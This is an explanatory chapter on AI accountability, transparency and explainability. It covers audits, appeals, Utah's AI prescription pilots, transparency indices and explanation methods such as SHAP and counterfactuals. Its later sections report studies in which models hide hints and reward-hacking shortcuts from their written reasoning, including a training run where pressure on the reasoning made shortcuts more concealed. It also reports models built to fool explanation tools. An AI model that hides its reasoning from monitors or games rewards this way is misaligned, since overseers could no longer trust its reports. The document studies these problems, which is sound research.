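To assign named owners, an organization lists the decisions behind a system, such as which data to buy and where to set the refusal limit, and puts one person's name beside each. Many managers use a chart that separates the people who do the work from the one person with "yes or no authority" over it. The chart is worthless if that person cannot actually say no, for instance because the sales department controls the launch date.

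Decision logs record the data, model version and output behind each decision, along with any change a person made. Version records list what changed in the model, when, and who approved it. Together they make decisions traceable, but a log that reads only "model 3.2, refused" would not lead anyone to the phone bill. A supplier may also hold the logs, and documentation easily stops matching the software it describes, as Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, the report of a workshop with 30 experts. They add that detailed logs can become a form of surveillance.

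Before launch, the team carries out an impact assessment describing the system's purpose, the people it may affect and the harms it may cause. The team should then decide whether to proceed, change the design or stop. If the launch date is already fixed, the assessment can only justify a decision already made. One way to check whether assessments influence decisions is to ask whether any has ever changed a project.

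Auditors compare a system or organisation with stated requirements and report where it falls short. Internal auditors usually get better access, but they answer to the management they examine. External auditors are more independent, but the organisation may restrict what they see. Kroll and colleagues warn that testing a system only through its inputs and outputs is the weakest available way to examine it. An audit can also miss serious faults if its scope is too narrow. If auditors fed a thousand invented applicants into the bank's model, it might handle every one correctly, and the auditors would not discover that real files contain other people's debts. New York City's law requiring audits of some hiring tools does not remove this problem.

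An appeal starts with the applicant's objection and her evidence, and should end with a new decision by someone who has the power to change the old one. Automated loan decisions make this harder because a computer can process only the kinds of information it was built to receive (Blog of the APA, American Philosophical Association, 2023). The bank's model has no input for "this bill is not mine", so running it again will produce the same estimate of 14 percent. A person has to investigate the entry and remove it, after which the estimate falls to 6 percent and the refusal no longer stands. According to Ahn's conceptual study *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), a wrongly refused applicant should get the reason, a way to complain, a correction and, if necessary, compensation. If appeals almost never change a decision, the decisions may be excellent, or reviewers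 may just be confirming what the screen shows.

### Loosening review: Utah's acne pilot

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Physician review loosens in three stages, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

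In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. Bovens would call this control, since accountability in the narrow sense concerns what an actor has already done. After the 100th patient, the pilot depends on retrospective review.

Weekly samples are better at finding faults in the system than at protecting individual patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 at random. Any one bad prescription has a 10 percent chance of being checked. If a fault affects 5 percent of all prescriptions, the first week's sample has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them, and the chance rises to about 99 percent within four weeks. The physician would still have to recognise the fault, and most of the affected patients would still have to notice the problem themselves.

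The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a 12-month contract between the Utah office and its partners, makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, a restriction that directly addresses Nissenbaum's fourth barrier. The agreement also preserves legal remedies for physical harm for patients, third parties and the state, under any law it does not waive. But that clause excludes the Division of Professional Licensing, the state body that enforces Utah's licensing laws and is a party to the agreement.

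Doctors had already complained about being left out of an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day. The board had reached a judgement, but its letter was only a recommendation, and by October the state had added three more AI pilots, including the acne pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

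The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned in May that staged designs make human review episodic instead of continuous. They do, but reviewing every prescription forever would remove much of the reason for using the system. The standard an AI system must meet before review loosens matters more. For another prescription-renewal pilot, run by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce lists thresholds of more than 98 percent physician agreement with the system in the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000. Legion must also report complaints and adverse outcomes to the state every month.

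### The nearest human

A person who supervises an AI system may end up taking the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and abruptly returned control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, but much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' mistakes.

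Operators sometimes deserve blame. According to Jenkins and colleagues, effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. It is unfair to treat an operator who lacked these as the main culprit.

A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab shows how hard it can be for outsiders to apply the test. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at the school. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

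The companies give partial accounts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outlook India*, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*The Next Web*, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

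These statements could all be true, because software can work as designed on outdated data and a person can approve the result. But Amodei's statement leaves open whether that person had the time and information to reject the target. The pace of the strikes doesn't resolve this, since many people may have been working in parallel. If the Pentagon blames only the officer who approved the strike and never examines the data or the pace, it will have created a moral crumple zone, but the blame may be deserved if it finds that the officer ignored clear warnings. Until it publishes its findings, the public cannot judge whether blaming the officer would be fair.

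### Accountability for AI agents

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make many of these problems worse. One agent may combine a model from one company with tools and data from several others. Jenkins and colleagues note that a supervisor may see only the final output, even if the mistake happened several steps earlier in a tool that someone else runs. They call for models of responsibility that identify who controls each part of the work, what evidence an investigator would need from each party, and when a duty to monitor or compensate passes from one party to another. The workshop did not test these research proposals.

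Cranefield and Oren ask instead what an agent would need to give an account of itself. In their fictional example, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake because it met an obstacle missing from its map. A human operator asks why it did not request a new map. The robot answers that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. Several drones then break down, and the operator's supervisor questions the operator and finds that the operator should have consulted a technician. Asking for an account thus reveals faults in both the robots' rules and the operator's order.

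The example assumes that the robot reports its reasons correctly, which is a strong assumption for systems whose explanations may not match what produced their behaviour. Cooper and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Algorithms have no moral agency, so the phrase "accountable algorithms" draws attention away from the people who build and use them. Cranefield and Oren's proposal can still hold if the agent only supplies information and answers questions. An agent at the bank could tell the ombudsman within seconds that it had relied on the phone bill, but the bank would still have to justify relying on it and pay the applicant.

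## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom, and how it is measured

The ombudsman in the loan case saw the bank's file because it had the power to demand it. The applicant has no such power, so what she learns depends on what the bank discloses. A promise to be transparent leaves most of the details undecided. The bank could disclose its training data, its model, its test results, what the model is used for, or who built and owns it. It could tell the public, its customers, a regulator or an auditor. It could disclose the information before launch, with each decision or only on request, and in any form from a database to a phone call.

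### What a regulator and an applicant need

The table shows how these choices might look for different audiences of the bank, using invented details.

| Audience | What they need | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | The entries in her own record that raised her estimate, and who reported them | With the refusal | A short letter |
| The banking regulator | Error rates across all loans, and how the bank checks the data it buys | Before launch and after major changes | A technical report, with staff available for questions |
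| An auditor | The model and a sample of real files | During the audit | Direct access under a confidentiality agreement |
| The public | That the bank uses a model, what for, and who supplied it | At any time | A web page |

If the applicant and the regulator swapped documents, neither would find them very useful. The regulator would see one doubtful entry in one file and couldn't tell how common such errors are. The applicant might learn that the model wrongly refuses 3 percent of reliable borrowers, but not whether she is one of them. Publishing everything to everyone would not solve this, because it would expose her credit record and make the few lines she needs hard to find.

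### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and registers

Developers have standard documents for some of these disclosures. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet records why and how someone collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned it, and which uses it suits. The bank's datasheet might mention that the credit bureau matches bills to people by name. A careful reader could guess from this that the bureau sometimes confuses people who share a name, without seeing anyone's file.

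Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents that state what a trained model is for, which uses its makers advise against, and how well it performs, preferably with separate results for different groups of people. Separate results matter because a model that is accurate overall may do badly for one group, such as applicants under 25.

Both formats have a section for ethical considerations, but Yurrita and colleagues point out that neither gives specific guidance on identifying ethical issues, which technical staff often find hard. A developer can therefore fill in the section honestly and still leave out the most important issue because they didn't recognize it.

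AI companies publish system cards with new models to report how they tested for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. A card can also describe the filters, usage rules and monitoring around the model, but the company decides how much to include. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) compares how two of OpenAI's system cards describe enforcement of the company's usage rules. The GPT-4 card described human reviewers, automated classifiers, and warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. The card for o3, a later model, gave much less detail, noting for example that the model can refuse to call the image generator if a request may break the rules.

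These documents help only people who already know that a system exists. Public registers let residents discover government algorithms they had never heard of. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in September 2020, with entries that explain in plain language what a system does, which data it uses and how people oversee it. But a register omits any system that officials don't submit, and a register of government systems would not include a private bank's loan model.

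### IEEE 7001: a separate level for each audience

The bank could produce all the relevant documents and still not know whether it had disclosed enough. IEEE tried to provide a scale for measuring transparency in its standard IEEE 7001. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and meaningful to the person who receives it.

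The draft distinguishes five stakeholder groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For each level, the assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the required property. The final standard also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

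Level 1 for the public requires designers to build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system must identify itself at the start of any interaction. A chat assistant on the bank's website would fail if it had a human name and photograph and never said it was software. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects.

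Certifiers need very different information. At the lowest level of disclosure, they get a technical specification and documents showing how the maker checked that the system works correctly and suits its purpose. At higher levels, they may also get the source code, the materials needed to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from.

Each group has its own scale, so good documentation for certifiers cannot make up for telling the public nothing, whereas the averages in VDE SPEC 90012 allow this. A low level does not necessarily mean that a system is poorly designed. The drafters set level 1 at what well-designed systems already did or could easily do, and some of the higher levels required solutions that researchers were still working on.

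The refused applicant is hard to place in this scheme. Winfield and colleagues list loan recommendation systems among those it covers, but the users of the bank's model are arguably its staff. If the applicant counts as a member of the public, the levels that apply to her concern notice and data collection, while answers to "why did you do that?" belong to the users' scale. An assessor could then give the bank a high level for users even if it never tells her why she was refused.

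### One word, different duties

IEEE 7001 defines transparency, but *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, found that no two of seven other documents had a fully compatible conception of it. The seven included the EU's AI Act, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, the terminology standard ISO 22989, VDE SPEC 90012 and the process standard IEEE 7000. The researchers asked two dozen questions about each document, such as whether it relates transparency to training data or names auditors as an audience, and answered yes, no or unclear.

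All seven documents treat transparency as dependent on the audience, but they differ on who that audience is and what to disclose. Only the AI Act and VDE SPEC 90012 specifically address regulators and public authorities, and only four documents explicitly mention testing or auditing organisations. All but ISO 22989 explicitly include people who are affected by a system without using it. All but IEEE 7000 connect transparency with explaining particular outputs, and ISO 22989 does not require disclosure that a system uses AI.

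The bank could therefore call its model transparent under one document's definition while failing to meet another's. For example, it could follow IEEE 7000 without explaining any individual refusal, or satisfy ISO 22989 without telling applicants that it used a model.

Some of these differences are harmless, since ISO 22989 mainly defines terms and IEEE 7000 covers engineered systems in general. Genovesi and colleagues also had to interpret vague passages and describe their work as a pilot study. But they found the definition of transparency unclear or missing in three of the documents, including VDE SPEC 90012, which nevertheless grades transparency from A to G. An organisation that promises transparent AI should at least say which definition it means.

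### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other products depend. The latest edition, by Wan and colleagues, appeared in December 2025 and scored 13 companies, each on its flagship model as of May 2025.

The Index consists of 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as how people use it and how the company enforces its rules. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently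 and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. They resolved disagreements by discussion, then let the companies respond before settling the final scores.

The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning an average of 15 percent of the points. They averaged 25 percent for data on how people use the models, 26 percent for computing power, 29 percent for indicators of the model's impact and 31 percent for how they acquired training data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate the model. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

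Disclosure was better where it helped the company. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, which also serve as good advertising. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks.

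The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell most of the way back in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable because both the indicators and the companies changed. In the 2025 edition, 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The four companies scored for the first time averaged 21.5, while the nine also scored in 2024 averaged about 49. The new companies and stricter questions therefore explain part of the fall.

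But some companies did become less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

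### What a transparency score leaves out

A high score does not establish that the disclosures are true. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which proposes a different scoring method, notes that the 2024 edition of the Index relied on developers' cooperation and self-reported information. The 2025 edition still depends largely on what companies say. For example, IBM disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. That earns the point for cost, but an outsider would need IBM's accounts to check the figure.

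The score also partly measures how much a company cooperates. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, and the response period added almost ten points to the average company's score. A developer can earn some points by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers and cannot measure their electricity use, but the public still does not learn how much electricity training used.

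Every indicator counts equally, so a company earns one point for disclosing its organisation chart, one for disclosing its main sources of licensed training data, and one for releasing its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. DeepSeek scored 32 and Amazon 39, although anyone can download and test DeepSeek's model and nobody outside Amazon's control can do this with Amazon's. Which company is more transparent therefore depends on whether someone wants to read about a model or examine it directly.

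The Index also does not measure whether anyone used the information, so a company could earn 95 points for documents that no customer, journalist or regulator ever opened.

### Seeing a system without controlling it

Even accurate disclosures that people read may change nothing. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, that insight produces knowledge, and that knowledge lets people govern the system and hold it accountable. They describe ten limitations of this ideal, several of which show how one of these steps can fail.

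People can see disclosed information without understanding it, as Kroll and colleagues argued about source code. Organisations can exploit this by disclosing too much. Ananny and Crawford give the example of an organisation that must share its records and prints them all on hundreds of reams of paper, so that readers struggle to find anything incriminating.

Understanding what is disclosed may also not give people control. Disclosure works by shaming people or prompting someone to act against them, so it has little effect on a company that is immune to shame and answers to nobody. Ananny and Crawford cite data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far withstood calls for transparency. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do. The applicant may understand that a bank relies on unchecked records and still have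 no better bank to go to.

Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and organisations it connects, as well as inside it. The loan case supports this recommendation, because the error was in the credit bureau's records, not in the bank's model.

Ananny and Crawford's argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often disclosure fails. It is effective against the view that transparency is sufficient for accountability, but much less effective against Winfield and colleagues' more modest view that accountability is impossible without transparency. Ananny and Crawford accept that looking inside a system can provide insight and prompt further investigation.

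The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders can find errors the makers missed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Tiny Images, a dataset of about 80 million small pictures, by automatically searching the web for nouns from a lexical database. Other researchers had used it for more than a decade when, in 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. They could inspect the labels because the dataset was public. The makers apologised, withdrew the dataset and asked others to delete their copies.

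Publishing numbers also lets readers catch smaller mistakes, including one in the Index. Wan and colleagues report scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but 46 and 31 in others. Only the second pair produces the published average of 40.69.

The Tiny Images case also shows how slowly this can work, since the slurs were publicly available for years. Somebody needs the skill, the time and a reason to look. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, put this condition in their subtitle: "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

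That audience need not be experts. The applicant could not audit the bank's model, but she would immediately recognise that the phone bill was not hers. An auditor with full access to the model and her file might see only an ordinary unpaid bill. Showing the applicant a few lines of her own record would do more to expose this error than publishing the whole model.

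## Explainability: how explanations are produced, and whether they are true

Somebody has to choose those few lines, and with a complex model the choice is not obvious. The bank's model may combine hundreds of inputs, so the effect of an unpaid bill could depend on the applicant's income and her other debts. Software can list the inputs that seem to matter most, but a clear list may still misrepresent how the model reached its estimate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. An applicant who understands an explanation usually still cannot tell whether it is faithful.

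### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation explains why a model made a single decision, such as the refusal of one loan. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its decisions. The two can differ sharply. If very few applicants have ever been bankrupt, bankruptcy may hardly affect the bank's lending overall and still be the whole reason for one refusal.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, like a scorecard that adds and subtracts points. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the best explanation of such a model "is the model itself". Developers who use a complex model, such as a large neural network, usually add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. This explanation simplifies the model and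 can misrepresent it. Interpretable models avoid this risk, though researchers disagree about whether they are less accurate.

Being able to follow a model does not settle how to explain its decisions, however, and even a very simple scorecard leaves a choice.

### Two correct explanations of one refusal

In this invented example, a lender gives each applicant a score of 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 2 × missed payments, and approves anyone who scores at least 12. An applicant with an income of 28,000 euros and two missed payments scores 14 − 4 = 10, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant earns 30,000 euros, has missed one payment and scores 13.

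One way to explain the refusal is to divide the three-point gap between her and the average applicant among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, does this with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. The contribution of an input is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

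Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of input i, F is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. |F| and |S| are the numbers of inputs in F and S. The exclamation mark means multiplying together all whole numbers up to that one, with 0! = 1. Finally, v(S) is the score the model would be expected to give if one knew only the applicant's values for the inputs in S. For this scorecard, that means using average values for the rest:

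| Inputs taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 30 − 2 × 1 = 13 |
| Income only | 0.5 × 28 − 2 × 1 = 12 |
| Missed payments only | 0.5 × 30 − 2 × 2 = 11 |
| Both | 0.5 × 28 − 2 × 2 = 10 |

The bracketed term in the formula is the change in the score when input i joins the group. Adding her income lowers the score from 13 to 12 if income comes first, and from 11 to 10 if it comes after the missed payments. The fraction gives each order a weight of one half, so income contributes −1. The same calculation for missed payments gives −2, and the two contributions add up to the gap of −3.

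The order makes no difference here because the scorecard adds its parts. If a model lowered the score more for missed payments at low incomes, the order would matter, and the formula would average over all the orders. That takes a lot of computing because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each added input. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million groups, so SHAP software usually estimates the values.

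Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine three properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, an absent input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. But the contributions still depend on which borrower the applicant is compared with. The applicant's income contributes 0 instead of −1 when the comparison is a borrower who earns 28,000 euros, has missed one payment and would just be approved.

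A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, ideally the smallest one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, turns the search for it into a minimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k \in F} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

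The applicant's real data are x, and x′ is an altered version of them. The model's score for the altered version is f<sub>w</sub>(x′), where w is the model's fixed weights. The target score y′ is 12. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target, and the software raises λ until the altered score is close enough to y′. "Arg min" means the x′ that makes the whole expression smallest.

The distance d(x, x′) is the sum of the changes to each input k, from x<sub>k</sub> to x′<sub>k</sub>, each divided by MAD<sub>k</sub>. MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the median for that input. A change therefore counts as small if people often differ by that much.

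The applicant needs two more points, which she could get with 4,000 euros more income or one fewer missed payment. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 8,000 euros for income and 1 for missed payments. The income change then has a distance of 4,000/8,000 = 0.5 and the payment change a distance of 1/1 = 1, so the method recommends a higher income. If the deviation for income were 3,000 euros instead, the income change would have a distance of about 1.33, and the method would recommend one fewer missed payment. The recommendation changes because the other people in the data differ, although the applicant and the scorecard are the same.

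Both kinds of explanation are correct, but they can lead to different advice. By the Shapley values, missed payments matter twice as much as income, which suggests that the applicant should work on her payment record. The counterfactual may instead point to earning more. The advice can differ because Shapley values divide up her distance from the average applicant, while a counterfactual concerns her distance from approval.

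The choice matters most if the record is wrong. If one of the two missed payments were for another person's phone bill, a letter about income might lead her to look for a better-paid job, while a letter about missed payments would give her a reason to check her record. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one may concern something the person cannot change.

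They also warn against reading too much into what a counterfactual leaves out. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of its counterfactuals changed a Black student's race, which showed that race affected those predictions. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one of the changes that would have altered the result.

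### Testing whether explanations are faithful

Anyone can check an explanation of the scorecard against its formula, but nobody has a comparable reference for a large neural network, so researchers have had to test explanation methods indirectly.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods for producing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's output. In one test, they replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. Faithful maps should differ greatly in both tests, because almost nothing the original model learned is present in the other.

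Two simple methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Those maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A doctor shown such a map of a scan could see a neatly outlined tumour and conclude that the model had found it, even though an edge detector would have drawn much the same picture.

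A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A failure may therefore be due to the test images as much as the method.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed substantially when the weights did, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a map can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. The test can rule out a bad method, but passing it doesn't establish that a method is faithful.

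Another approach is to compare several explanation methods on the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One held seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because it had 20 inputs to rank. But the methods LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed when they ranked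 regions of photographs, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings.

In another study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. This is worrying because a bank that has to give reasons in a letter could choose whichever method produces the least embarrassing ones.

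Disagreement between explanation methods does not prove that any of them is wrong, since Shapley values and counterfactuals disagreed about the scorecard and both were right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare practitioners a difficult choice, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because the methods could still agree on a wrong answer.

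A dishonest developer can also design a model to make explanation methods give misleading results. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how to do this with LIME and SHAP. Both methods feed a model altered versions of a person's data and measure how its output changes. Many of these versions don't resemble any real person's data, so Slack and colleagues could build models that detected them. The models discriminated by race or sex when the data looked real, but switched to a harmless rule when it looked artificial. The explanations then tended to show the harmless rule.

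Such a model still discriminates on real data, so an auditor could catch it by feeding it real applicants' records and comparing the results for men and women. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

Explanations can be unreliable even when the developer is honest. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied a family of methods, including SHAP, in which the input features' contributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. They proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, people who use only these contributions to predict what would happen if an input changed cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing.

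This is because a contribution shows how a feature's current value affects the score relative to the average, but advice requires knowing how the score would change if that value changed. An applicant's income may contribute +1 because people with her income score better than average, yet in a flexible model, earning more could lower her score. The scorecard avoids this problem because each extra euro of income changes the score by the same amount. An income 2,000 euros below average contributes −1, so each extra thousand euros adds half a point.

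The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about any particular bank's model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, and simpler methods were often more reliable. They propose running the model many times with different inputs instead of using an attribution method. A bank that wants to know whether 4,000 euros more income would change its decision can enter the higher income and see.

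### Language models that write out their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it includes everything that affected the answer. It still looks like a much more direct explanation than a list of contributions, because anyone can read it and it comes early enough that it could have influenced the answer.

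Explanations that a model gives afterwards are even less reliable. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. Tracing of this kind can expose a false explanation, but the researchers said it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

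Also in 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the reasoning that models write before answering. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

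Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a shortcut earned a high score without solving the problem. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

Both models are now old, and a model can easily use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. On a long task, a model may need its written reasoning to keep track of the work, which would make it harder to leave out something important. The experiments are therefore better evidence that written reasoning can omit a decisive influence than of how often it does so in current models.

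Training can make the omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which the grading process had access to a model's written reasoning and so put pressure on it. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

During the run, the model's use of words connected with shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the wording stayed about the same, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

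The written reasoning had become more misleading. If the model took 100 shortcuts in a given period at the start, and that number rose by 26 percent, in line with the signs in its solutions, then these figures imply that it took about 11 shortcuts silently at the start and 46 at the end. Someone who monitored only the wording would have seen a drop of more than half and concluded that the training was working.

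One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the mechanism is simple. If a regulator fined the bank for every refusal letter that mentioned the applicant's neighbourhood, the bank would soon stop mentioning it, whether or not the model still used it.

A model that can easily control its written reasoning could also more easily leave things out of it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this ability. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody could have used it then to judge how far to trust the model's reasoning.

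### What the law counts as an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it did not, partly because the regulation explicitly mentions such an explanation only in Recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble.

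In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how an automated decision is made and its result.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, it told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The Viennese court that referred the case said there were clear signs that this information was false.

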